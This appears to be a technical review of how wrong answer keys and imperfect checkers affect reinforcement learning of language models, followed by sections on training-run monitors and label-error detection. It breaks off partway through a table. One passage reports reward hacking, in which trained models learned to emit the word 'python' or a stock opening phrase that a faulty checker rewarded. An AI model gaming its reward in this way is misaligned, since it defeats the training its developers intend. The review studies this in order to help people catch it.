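When rule-based checkers make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers, such as 0.5 when the stored answer is 1/2. On MATH-500, a common test of 500 maths problems, one such checker rejected 10.4% of correct attempts and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as the judge rejected 16.2% of correct attempts and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Tests for code also tend to accept wrong programs, because they can miss the cases where a program fails.

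A checker's settings also affect which answers it accepts. Four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers after they were rewritten in a different form. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the stored answer was 10,000 or more.

Reading the attempts that earned no reward often shows whether the stored answer or the checker is wrong. If the attempts give the stored answer in another notation, the checker is wrong. If most of them give the same value and it differs from the stored answer, the most likely explanation is that the stored answer is wrong, although the model may be repeating the same mistake.

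### The case for tolerance

In 2025, two groups reported that RLVR worked surprisingly well with bad rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Matching the true answer | 29.1 |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
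| Putting any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

To obtain wrong answers, they took the model's most common answer to each training question and kept the questions on which it was wrong.

Their explanation is that training brought out a habit the model already had. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. After training on any of the uninformative rewards, it used code about 90% of the time or more. Making every response begin with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy by 15.0 points without any training.

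Most of these rewards failed to improve Llama and OLMo models. Even Qwen's score on AIME 2025, a maths contest held after the model's training data ended, changed by only −0.4 to +4.5 points with rewards other than the true answers. Qwen may also have memorised part of MATH-500. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

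It is still unclear why random rewards help, since the average advantage is zero for both right and wrong attempts. Two proposed explanations don't require the model to learn anything from the rewards. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. They show that it can favour whatever the model already tends to write. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is.

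In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on some questions, so that wrong attempts earned 1 and correct ones 0. With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. The model learned nothing at 50%, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

### Correct answers among the wrong ones

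In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) looked at 20 of the supposedly wrong answers from *Spurious Rewards* and found that 8 were right. Some questions had several valid answers, but the dataset stored only one. In other cases, the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent expression.

They then used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each question, and a standard checker and a GPT-5 judge to find answers in the dataset that matched the list. Removing these matches cut the data by 16.4% and left 12,769 questions with wrong answers. Finally, they checked 100 examples by hand and found no errors by the judge.

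If the true share were 16.4%, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct answers only about 1% of the time. The cleaning may therefore have missed some correct answers, in which case the experiments that follow understate the harm.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained only on the remaining wrong answers than when trained on clean data. It also scored 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, two sets of contest problems. The average drop grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

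In *Spurious Rewards*, wrong answers beat the format reward by about 10 points on MATH-500. After the cleaning, they did no better than the format reward and up to 5.6 points worse. This suggests that the hidden correct answers supplied much of the useful signal, though the two papers' training settings weren't identical.

"Destructive" is still a strong word for the result, because the model trained entirely on wrong answers beat the untrained one when each had a single attempt per question. It did worse, by up to 6.1 points, when each had several attempts and needed only one success. The dispute is partly about the baseline, since Shao and colleagues emphasise the gain over the untrained model, while Zhu and Kang emphasise the loss compared with training on clean data. Shao and colleagues also warned that Qwen models improve with almost any reward and said researchers should test their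 methods on other models; they did not conclude that correct answers are unimportant.

Zhu and Kang also trained five improved versions of GRPO on data with 50% wrong answers. All five ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on clean data, and none clearly beat ordinary GRPO trained on the same noisy data. Only one of them, PGFC, corrects for faulty rewards. They gave it the true error rate, but it assumes that errors occur at random, whereas a wrong stored answer rewards the same mistake every time.

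### A higher reward for a worse model

During training on wrong answers, the average reward was 149% higher than on clean data. Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, was 9% lower on average. The trained models' answers were 5.2% to 23.9% shorter, depending on the share of wrong answers. On AIME, the average length fell from 1,343 tokens to 932 when every stored answer was wrong.

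An engineer who saw only the reward would prefer the faulty run. Zhu and Kang describe a confirmation-bias loop in which the model receives rewards for mistakes it already tends to make, so it explores less and its reasoning gets shorter.

This depends on where the wrong answers came from. A question entered the dataset because the model's most common answer to it was wrong, so the model was already giving that answer more often than the right one. If the model gives the wrong answer in 40% of attempts and the right one in 16%, storing the wrong one makes the reward 150% higher before training has changed anything. The 149% may therefore reflect how the questions were chosen more than how fast the model learns mistakes.

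Random wrong answers should look quite different. Zhu and Kang replaced the stored answers with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. If an attempt matches such a number by luck one time in 1,000, a batch of 64 questions with 16 attempts each has about one match. The reward then stays close to zero, which anyone watching the reward curve would notice.

The damage was also worse, with scores 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. This would be surprising if unmatched answers only wasted questions. One possible reason is that the few chance matches supplied nearly all the training signal, each with an advantage of up to 3.87, and these runs had no penalty for drifting from the original model.

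Using the model's own wrong answers as the answer key doesn't always raise the reward. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced true answers with the model's most common wrong answer, and the reward usually fell as the share of wrong answers grew. They had chosen questions that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so on many of them the right answer was probably more common than any wrong one. If 12 of 16 attempts are right and 3 share a mistake, marking that mistake as correct lowers the initial reward from 0.75 to 0.19.

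Most of the models tested stayed close to their clean-data results when up to 30% of the answers were wrong. On maths and science, Qwen models tolerated 70% wrong answers, while Llama models deteriorated from 50%. For Llama on maths, the reward curves were nearly identical whatever the share of wrong answers, so they could not be used to tell clean data from corrupted data.

### Real annotation errors in BIRD

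Experiments with synthetic errors don't show how much ordinary human mistakes matter. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 random training items from BIRD, the collection of database questions with stored queries, and corrected 372 of them (62%) by hand. One author proposed each correction and another checked it.

They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion weights, on the original and the corrected items. On a test set whose errors had been fixed, models trained on the original items scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected items. The PGFC method didn't reliably help, and models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on the corrected items.

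This is probably the most useful result for practitioners, because the errors are real and all five models did worse with them. The smallest gaps are less certain, since a score on about 500 questions has a standard error of roughly two points.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the loss comes from learning wrong queries and how much from having fewer usable questions. If the models never produced the 372 faulty queries, those items gave no signal, and the models in effect trained on 228 questions instead of 600. A run on just those 228 would separate the two effects, but Zhu and Kang don't report one. If its results matched those of the run on all 600 originals, deleting the faulty items would gain nothing, and only correcting them would help.

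### The threshold for random errors

For errors that strike at random, there is a theory of when learning fails. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise a checker by

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR},$$

where TPR is the share of correct attempts it accepts and FPR the share of wrong attempts it accepts. The rule-based checker on MATH-500 has a $J$ of about 0.90, and the language-model judge about 0.50. In a simplified model of GRPO, the probability $p$ of a wrong attempt changes at the rate

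$$\dot{p} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, wrong attempts die out. If it is zero, the model drifts, and if it is negative, wrong attempts take over. As long as $J$ stays positive, noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends, hence the paper's title.

A checker that sometimes rejects correct attempts can make training much slower. With a perfect checker, $p$ eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, where $t$ is training time, so cutting errors tenfold requires training for about three times as long. With false rejections, $p$ falls as $1/t$, and the same improvement requires training for ten times as long.

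Real runs stop before then. In a coding experiment by Rad and colleagues, models trained with clean rewards ended at 20.8%. Models trained at $J = 0.3$ ended at 16.0% when most grading errors were rejections of correct answers, and at 14.6% when most were acceptances of wrong ones. Many runs also include a penalty for moving away from the original model, and this penalty can keep the model from reaching the clean-reward result however long training lasts.

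The theory fits Lv and colleagues' Qwen results, since reversing 40% of rewards gives $J = 0.2$ and reversing 50% gives $J = 0$. It doesn't fit the Llama model, which collapsed at $J = 0.4$.

It also explains why a wrong stored answer is worse than random noise. In the example with 16 attempts, the checker rejects every correct attempt and accepts every wrong one, so $J = -1$ for that question. A dataset in which half the stored answers are wrong therefore mixes questions that improve the model with questions that can make it worse. The outcome depends on how much the skills learned from questions with correct stored answers carry over to the rest.

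The effect of random errors also depends on how they are grouped. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) agrees with Rad and colleagues that informative but noisy rewards mainly affect training speed. In its experiments, reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by no more than 2 points, but reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Groups in which every attempt is correct may explain the difference. Reversing all 16 rewards in such a group leaves every advantage at zero. Reversing each reward with a probability of 10% changes at least one in 81% of these groups, and if only one is reversed, that correct attempt gets an advantage of −3.87.

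### Active and inactive wrong answers

Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of wrong answer by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems. The inactive wrong answers were text that the model was unlikely to write, and the active ones were wrong answers it had just produced. Before this training, the model averaged 24.8% on six maths tests.

| Share of wrong answers | Average accuracy, inactive | Average accuracy, active |
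|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Active wrong answers at a rate of 10% did about as much damage as inactive ones at 30%. At 90%, active wrong answers left the model worse than it was before training. They are a harsher test than most real datasets provide, because a wrong answer stored in a dataset stays the same and the model may never produce it.

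Early in training, the model's most common answer became more accurate on both clean and mislabelled questions, and accuracy on the mislabelled ones fell behind only later. Image classifiers similarly learn the correct pattern before memorising wrong labels. Choosing examples with a low loss, a standard remedy in supervised learning, cut accuracy from 35.5% to 18.1% with 50% active wrong answers. In GRPO, a low loss often means that all the attempts at a question got the same reward.

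Their own method replaces a stored answer with the model's most common answer if that answer has been stable and is becoming more frequent. With half the answers wrong, this raised accuracy to 41.9% for active errors and 44.9% for inactive ones. It would probably help much less with Zhu and Kang's wrong answers, because there the model's most common answer was the wrong one.

### Mistakes that a model can exploit

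Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. Random flips and a model's own wrong answers are different faults, so the papers on each side conflict less than their titles suggest. The most dangerous error is a wrong acceptance that the model can learn to trigger. In one controlled experiment on arithmetic tasks, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% because the checker accepted responses that contained the word "python". In another case, a language-model judge accepted stock opening phrases, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

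Accepting wrong answers sometimes does little harm. Incomplete tests for Python exercises raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new exercises by only 0.20. The reward curve rises whether or not the wrong answers harm the model, so an engineer can't tell from the curve whether harm has occurred.

The evidence for this is narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few trained a model with more than 32 billion weights. Nobody had yet studied faulty checkers in training agents that carry out long tasks.

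### What to measure beside the reward

Gupta and Joshi recommend logging a trusted reward alongside the training reward and advise against using entropy as a sign of health. A 9% drop in entropy is hard to notice without a clean run for comparison, and it can accompany ordinary learning. More varied answers don't show that training is going well either. In tests with only eight training questions, Rahman and colleagues found that Llama's answers stayed more varied than Qwen's, but Llama's accuracy on new problems improved less. Shorter answers are also ambiguous, because a model may have stopped repeating itself.

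The trusted reward can come from a few hundred held-out questions with carefully checked answers. If the training reward keeps rising while the trusted reward stalls or falls, the stored answers and the checker are the first things to inspect. In Zhu and Kang's run trained on wrong answers, accuracy on the test problems peaked near step 200 and then declined, while the clean run improved until about step 600. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 75%, the standard error is about two points, so a 9-point loss would be visible but the 1.5-point loss from 10% wrong answers would not.

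A rising trusted score doesn't show that the training data is correct, since Qwen improved on MATH-500 even when it was rewarded only for supposedly wrong answers. To measure how much the errors harm training, an engineer has to correct a random sample of the questions and train the same model on the original and corrected versions, as Zhu and Kang did with BIRD.

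## Automatic monitors for a training run

A training monitor is a program that reads a run's measurements, usually while the model trains, and raises an alarm if they look wrong. A rule-based monitor checks for predefined symptoms, such as gradients near zero. A learned monitor is a classifier trained on the logs of runs known to be faulty or correct. Most monitors of both types look for mistakes in the training program, which limits what an engineer can learn from them about the data.

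### Rules for known symptoms

The older tools are rule-based. *TFCheck* (2019) presents an early one that either logs a warning or stops training, depending on how the user has configured it. DeepLocalize, from 2021, watches for numerical errors such as an infinite or undefined loss and traces them to a layer. AutoTrainer, from the same year, also tries to repair the run. *Repairing DNN Architecture* (2023) describes how it works:

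1. The user supplies a trained model and a file of settings, including the loss function, optimiser, batch size, learning rate and name of the dataset.
2. AutoTrainer trains the model and records its accuracy, loss and gradients.
3. It checks these records against rules for five symptoms: vanishing gradients, exploding gradients, "dying ReLU" (units whose output is stuck at zero), an oscillating loss and slow convergence.
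4. If it finds a symptom, it tries its built-in repairs one by one. After each, it continues training from the existing model and checks whether the symptom has gone.
5. If no repair works, it reports failure.

An automatic repair can remove the symptom of a data bug without fixing the bug. Suppose the gradients explode because somebody forgot to rescale the input columns. A lower learning rate may stabilize the gradients, and the monitor would then mark the problem as solved although the columns are still unscaled.

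*DeepDiagnosis* (2021) extends the list to eight symptoms and recommends fixes, mostly for faults in a model's structure. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) introduces TheDeepChecker, which works in three phases. It checks the input data, starting weights and initial loss before training, then tests whether the model can fit a single batch, and finally monitors the full run. The first phase is the most useful for data bugs because it examines the inputs. The single-batch test is much weaker because a network can memorise a batch of wrong labels.

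Rules like these also fire on healthy models. For *torchtest2*, Gwardys built a monitor in the style of AutoTrainer and DeepDiagnosis, with his own thresholds, and ran it for 100 steps on each model. It raised an alarm on 24 of 103 healthy models (23%) in one group and 24 of 191 (13%) in another. After he injected bugs, it raised an alarm on 66% of the faulty versions in the first group and 61% in the second. Many of these alarms also occurred on the same models without the bugs. Not counting those, the monitor detected 43% and 48% of the faulty versions.

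### Classifiers trained on faulty runs

A learned monitor needs thousands of labelled runs, far more than anyone has collected from real projects. *DeepFD* (2022) produced labelled runs by injecting faults into hundreds of working programs. Its classifier learned to recognise the faults from 20 features of the training log, such as the loss and accuracy at each epoch.

Jahan, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, developed this approach into a tool called DEFault. They built and applied it as follows:

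1. They collected 60 faulty programs from Stack Overflow, reproduced the faults and repaired them.
2. They injected faults into the repaired programs, sometimes several at once, and retrained each version 15 times. A version counted as faulty only if its accuracy was significantly worse than the original's. This produced 9,855 faulty and 4,797 correct programs.
3. They recorded 23 kinds of measurement at every epoch, including loss, accuracy, undefined weights, vanishing gradients, the learning rate and memory use.
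4. They trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, to tell faulty programs from correct ones.
5. If that forest reports a fault, seven more forests each look for one category: hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), layers, loss function, activation function, optimiser, weights or regularisation.
6. For a hyperparameter fault, four further forests check the learning rate, the batch size, the number of epochs and whether batching is switched off. For a layer fault, DEFault examines the model's structure and ranks the features that most influenced the verdict.

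DEFault was compared with four earlier tools, including UMLAUT, another rule-based monitor. The table shows recall, the share of faulty programs for which each tool gave the right answer. The 52 real programs come from the benchmark in *DeepFD*.

| Tool | Detects an injected fault | Detects a real fault | Names an injected fault's category | Names a real fault's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTrainer | 54% | 22% | 34% | 18% |
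| DeepLocalize | 72% | 67% | 20% | 12% |
| UMLAUT | 94% | 90% | 51% | 26% |
| DeepFD | 92% | 88% | 77% | 53% |
| DEFault | 98% | 94% | 92% | 63% |

All five did worse on the real programs, especially at identifying the fault. DEFault's 94% and 63% correspond to 49 and 33 of the 52 programs. The 63% is a generous measure because identifying any one of a program's faults counts as a success. Jahangirova and colleagues examined 36 of the programs in this benchmark and found an average of 3.2 faults in each.

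The 94% has a more basic problem. The paper describes all 52 programs as faulty, so a tool that called every program faulty would have 100% recall. With no correct programs in the set, no alarm can be false and precision must be 100%, but the paper reports 93%. The test may have included some repaired programs, or the paper may calculate precision in an unusual way.

*Deep4ge* (Jahan, 2026) tests the approach more strictly. Its dataset has 14,227 training runs from 59 programs, and 9,845 of the runs have one of 27 kinds of injected fault, in the same seven categories as DEFault. Jahan put all the runs of a program in either the training data or the test data. With this split, a random forest that used the full history of each run reached an F1 score of 82.5%, compared with 81.8% for calling every run faulty.

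The forest's balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of faulty and correct runs that it classified correctly) was 56.8%. Together with the F1 score and the class sizes, this implies that it flagged about 96% of the faulty runs and wrongly flagged about 82% of the correct ones.

DEFault's accuracy on its own test data was 97%, although those data came from a very similar collection. The DEFault paper describes a 70/15/15 split and doesn't mention keeping versions of the same program together. If related versions ended up on both sides, the classifier could have recognised the program instead of the fault, the same kind of leakage that inflated scores on D2A. Other differences may also contribute, such as Jahan not tuning the forest's settings and DEFault's data including programs with several faults.

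Waiting for a later epoch barely helped. When the forest used measurements from a single epoch, its Matthews coefficient stayed between 0.14 and 0.19 at every point from epoch 1 to epoch 50, compared with 0.227 when it used the full history. A monitor should therefore record how its signals change, not only their latest values.

### Monitors tested on data bugs

None of the 27 kinds of fault in Deep4ge concerns the data, because Jahan excluded the injection methods that change training data. DEFault excludes them too. Neither classifier has a category for data bugs, so on a run with wrong labels each can only report no fault or a fault in the program. The datasets contain no transformers, so the results may not apply to language models.

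DataGuardian, a prototype by Shah and colleagues, is designed specifically for data bugs. Its rules use thresholds from their study of gradients, weights and biases. Users can replace the thresholds, set how many layers must show a symptom before it counts, and choose whether an alarm interrupts training. The layer setting helps distinguish an isolated oddity from a fault affecting the whole network. After an alarm, DataGuardian lists the abnormal measurements, possible causes and suggested remedies.

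Shah and colleagues tested it on one dataset for each type of data:

| Data | Dataset | Correctly named faulty data | Correctly named missing preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Juliet | 12 of 15 runs | 10 of 15 runs |
| Text | Mozilla | 11 of 15 runs | 11 of 15 runs |
| Numeric | JDT | 12 of 15 runs | 11 of 15 runs |

That is 78% of the runs with faulty data and 71% of those with missing preprocessing. The individual figures are imprecise, since 12 successes in 15 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 93%.

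The results are hard to use because they include no false-alarm rate on clean runs. A program that reported faulty data every time would score 15 out of 15 in the first column. Running DataGuardian on cleaned versions of the same three datasets would give that rate.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

A monitor that tracks many statistics will raise false alarms even if the limit on each one seems strict. With a limit of three standard deviations, the 2,700 statistics of a network with 100 logged layers give about seven false alarms per check, assuming independent and normally distributed values. The chance that a check raises no false alarms is less than one in a thousand. A run with 100 checks would produce about 730 false alarms. Raising the limit to about 4.6 standard deviations would cut this to one per run, but only if the values are normally distributed. Gradients often have many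 more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce.

The statistics in a real network aren't independent either. The mean, minimum and variance of one layer's gradients tend to move together, so false alarms come in bunches. This doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but it makes a false alarm more convincing, because several measurements seem to agree.

How far to trust an alarm also depends on how common faults are. Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of faulty runs and 6.7% of clean ones, and one run in ten is faulty. Among 1,000 runs, the monitor would flag 80 of the 100 faulty runs and about 60 of the 900 clean ones. An alarm would then be right

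$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.10}{0.80 \times 0.10 + 0.067 \times 0.90} \approx 57\%$$

of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

| Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Share of runs that are faulty | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.7% | 10% | 57% |
| 80% | 6.7% | 2% | 20% |
| 80% | 23% | 10% | 28% |
| 96% | 82% | 10% | 12% |

The 23% is the false-alarm rate of the monitor in *torchtest2* on its first group of models. The last row uses the rates estimated for the Deep4ge forest, whose alarms would hardly be more informative than picking a run at random. DataGuardian's published results don't show whether it belongs near the first row or the third.

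A team can check an alarm by training the same model on data it already trusts and seeing whether the alarm comes back. Training again with a different random seed can also help, but it is a weaker check because some healthy models set off a rule due to how they are built, and they will do so with any seed. If false alarms were pure chance, two alarms in a row would be right about 94% of the time under the first row's conditions.

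### Injected faults and real ones

Researchers rely on injected faults because reproducible real ones are scarce. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) compared tools on artificial faults and only 9 real ones.

Even the "real" faults are often altered. Of the 36 programs that Jahangirova and colleagues examined in the DeepFD benchmark, only 2 were faithful to their original source and used realistic data. In one program, the benchmark's makers had changed the output layer from 9 units to 3,557 and replaced the loss function. In some others, they had cut the faulty version's training data by 20%, which adds a second fault that a detector could pick up. DEFault's 94% therefore mostly measures performance on modified versions of real bugs.

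Existing injection methods also cover a limited range of faults. Jahangirova and colleagues compared 305 faults with the methods in DeepCrime, a widely used injection tool, and found that DeepCrime could fully reproduce 20% of them. The share was 53% for faults in the DeepFD benchmark. The overall figure is low partly because DeepCrime works with only one library and has no method for mismatched data shapes, which account for a large part of the 305 faults.

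*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* measures how closely injected faults resemble real ones. For 86 real bugs, it compares the test inputs that a model with the real bug gets wrong with those that a model with an injected fault gets wrong. Faults injected before training were clearly more realistic than changes made to a finished model. For most methods that inject faults before training, an input that exposed the injected fault had a better than even chance of exposing the real one. The two sets of inputs still overlapped little, typically scoring 0.15 to 0.25 on a scale where 1 means identical.

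The match was weaker for the study's 19 data bugs, where the overlap always stayed below 0.4. This is partly expected, because many of the injected faults changed the program, for example by using a different optimiser. The study also compares finished models, so it doesn't show whether injected and real faults leave similar traces in the loss or gradients.

For monitors, the fall in DEFault's diagnosis rate from 92% on injected faults to 63% on real programs is more direct evidence. A tool that performs well on injected faults may still detect a fault in a real program, but its explanation of the fault is much less reliable. No comparable pair of figures seems to exist for data bugs.

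### Comparison with a trusted reference

Several newer tools compare each step with what a correct run would do instead of looking for general symptoms. In the conference talk *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, Jiang and Huang (2026) argued that the usual signals are too coarse and noisy to catch many training errors. Their tool, TrainCheck, which Jiang, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns rules from well-tested example programs. It records calls to library functions and changes to the model and optimiser, then looks for relations that always held under particular conditions. One rule is that copies of the same weights on different GPUs must stay equal, which the optimiser bug in BLOOM-176B violated.

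TrainCheck caught 18 of 20 real silent errors, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. Detectors that watched the loss, accuracy and gradient norm for spikes, stalled progress or unusual values caught only two, and in both cases the model had stopped learning. The unusual-value detectors raised alarms throughout training however the researchers tuned them, partly because a fast-falling loss looks abnormal.

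At least two of the 18 errors affected the data before it reached the model. In one, several data-loading processes used the same random seed and fetched identical examples. In the other, the input processor for Pixtral, a model that reads images and text, returned only the first item of every batch. TrainCheck had learned from a different model's example program that the processor's output must have as many items as its input, and it caught the second error with this rule.

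Wrong labels in a correctly formatted file would probably pass all such rules. To save space, TrainCheck stores a hash of each block of numbers, along with details such as its dimensions. This is enough to check whether two batches are identical, but not whether a picture of a cat is labeled "dog".

*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check language-model training before a long run. Its data check runs every row of a sample dataset through the training framework's data pipeline, then compares the resulting tokens and labels with those produced by the model's official tokenizer and chat template (the format for conversations). The check also covers the loss mask, which marks the tokens the model should learn to produce. A row passes only if everything matches exactly, and the check needs no GPU.

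Wen and colleagues tested five models on three frameworks and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. The data check was the first to detect 11 of the silent ones. In one case, the mask for GLM-5.3-Flash excluded the end-of-reply token, so the model was not trained when to end its reply.

By contrast, the checks on whole runs, which test whether training follows its recipe and stays stable, found only one silent problem before anything else did. Runs that passed these checks contained at least 16 silent problems. One run started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48 because the framework had loaded some weights incorrectly. It passed because its loss fell steadily.

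Both systems depend on a trustworthy reference. Comparison with an official tokenizer's output can show whether a sentence was tokenized correctly, but not whether the sentence is true. Comparing data with a reference is therefore much better at detecting faulty transformations than wrong content.

### Setting up a monitor

Automatic monitoring starts with reference runs, which train the same model with the same code on data that people have checked, using several random seeds. These runs show how much each signal varies when nothing is wrong. They also give an estimate of the false-alarm rate, but the estimate is rough if there are only a few runs. After 15 clean runs without an alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. It takes 59 such runs to put it below 5% at the same confidence level. A pipeline that trains every night collects that many in two months, while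 a team that trains one large model has to use smaller versions of it.

About ten signals are enough to begin with, and at least half of them should describe the data. Good choices are:

- the mean and standard deviation of each important input column, or the average length of a text
- the share of each class in recent batches
- the share of examples that have appeared before in the same epoch
- the loss for each class, on training data and on a validation set with checked labels
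- the gradient norm before clipping, and the ratio of first-layer to last-layer gradients

Data signals narrow down the cause of a bug more than training signals do. For example, a 24-fold rise in a column's mean suggests a change of units, whereas an exploding gradient has many possible explanations.

Each limit should be based on the variation in the clean runs. For the gradients of a single training step, *Plumbline* sets the limit at four times the measured noise. Steps with no known defect measured at most 3.44 times the noise, and failing steps with a known defect measured at least 4.35 times. The gap is narrow, so a limit copied from another project could easily fall outside it.

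Even ten signals need a persistence rule, which triggers an alarm only after a value stays abnormal for several checks. With a limit of three standard deviations and 100 checks, ten signals would otherwise give about 2.7 false alarms per run. Requiring three abnormal checks in a row would remove nearly all of them if successive checks were independent, but weights change slowly, so an abnormal value tends to last. If each abnormal check has a 50% chance of being followed by another, there is still about one false alarm in every three runs. Replaying the logs of the clean runs shows how many abnormal checks in a row the rule should require. Undefined values and exact mismatches should trigger an alarm at once, because a healthy run doesn't produce them.

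The next step is to break the data on purpose, for example by flipping 10% of the labels, leaving out the rescaling or shifting the labels by one row. The monitor should raise an alarm when the model is trained on each faulty copy, but not when it is trained on the clean data with the same seed. A monitor that misses these faults isn't ready for use, and one that catches them may still miss real ones, because injected faults only loosely resemble real faults.

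Finally, every alarm needs a stated action, or people will learn to ignore it. One possible set is:

| Alarm | Wait before it sounds | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, labels or mask differ from the reference | None | Don't start training; correct the pipeline |
| Undefined or infinite loss or gradient | None | Stop, and save the current and preceding batches |
| Column average or class share outside its clean range | Two checks in a row | Pause, and repeat the dataset checks on the newest data |
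| Loss for one class outside its clean range | Three checks in a row | Continue, and have someone read a sample of that class with its labels |
| Layer gradients outside their clean range | Three checks in a row | Continue, and train a small copy on the previous data for comparison |
| Brief departure in a single signal | Doesn't sound | Record it in the log |

The waiting times are only starting values. Stopping is a minor disruption for a small classifier but a major one for a large language model, so a team training the latter may prefer to save a checkpoint and investigate while the run continues. Whoever handles an alarm should record whether it pointed to a real fault. After a few dozen alarms, the team can use that record to calculate the monitor's precision on its own data, which none of the published tests can show.

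## Finding the faulty examples and repairing the data

An alarm about one class still leaves thousands of examples to check, and people can read only a few hundred. If 2% of 50,000 labels are wrong, a random sample of 500 contains about ten of them. If the examples are ranked well by how likely their labels are to be wrong, the top 500 can contain hundreds. A model trained on mostly correct labels tends to disagree with the wrong ones, and most of the rankings below use this disagreement but measure it in different ways.

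### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, build a table of given labels against probable true labels. The method works with any classifier that outputs probabilities:

1. Divide the data into, say, four parts. Train on three and predict the fourth, then rotate until every example has a prediction from a model that never trained on it. Remove duplicates first, because a model that has seen a copy can repeat its wrong label.
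2. For each class $j$, take the $n_j$ examples labelled $j$ and average the probability that the model gives to $j$. This average is the threshold for the class:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i:\,\tilde{y}_i = j} \hat{p}(j \mid x_i).$$

3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. Count the example in the table under its given label and the most probable of these classes. If no class reaches its threshold, leave the example out.
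4. Rescale each row of the table to match the number of examples with that label. The cells off the diagonal then estimate how many examples labelled A are really B, and so on.
5. Rank the suspects by the probability of the given label minus that of the likeliest other class, lowest first.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 for class A and 0.6 for class B. An example labelled A has a probability of 0.7 for B, and so at most 0.3 for A. Only B reaches its threshold, so the example counts as a probable B. Another example labelled A has 0.55 for B and 0.45 for A. Neither probability reaches its threshold, so the example stays out of the table, even though B has the higher probability.

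Separate thresholds matter most when classes are unbalanced. A model trained on few late parcels may give them an average probability of being late of only 0.3. A parcel labelled "on time" with a 0.4 probability of being late exceeds that threshold and is therefore suspect, even though the model still gives "on time" a higher probability.

The table can also reveal badly defined classes. In the table for ImageNet's training images, the largest off-diagonal cell held 645 images labelled "projectile" that were probably "missile", and another cell linked two separate classes that were both called "maillot". Merging or redefining the classes would solve this problem, but correcting individual labels would not.

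Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 after changing 20% of the labels. It found 86% of the wrong labels, and 67% of the labels it flagged were wrong. On 50,000 images, that means it flagged about 8,600 of the 10,000 wrong labels and about 4,200 correct ones.

Natural errors are harder to find. The method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class, but people also make more mistakes on blurred or unusual images. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that paid workers checked the flagged labels in ten test sets and found that 51% were wrong on average. The share ranged from 15 of 100 in MNIST to 275 of 307 in AudioSet, a collection of sound clips.

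Experts then reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images and found problems with 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the others. The method had flagged 11% of all images, so it had found only about a quarter of the faulty labels. Many of the faulty labels it missed were on images showing several objects. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found a mismatch on CIFAR-10 between the errors people recognise and those that confident learning flags.

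### An example's history in training

Confident learning requires extra models just to produce the held-out predictions. Several other methods use a log of the model's predictions for each training example during training. The table shows three made-up parcels and the probability the model gave to each parcel's recorded label after each of five epochs.

| Parcel | Probability of the recorded label | Average loss | Area under the margin | Times forgotten | Confidence | Variability |
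|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.70, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.11 | 2.67 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
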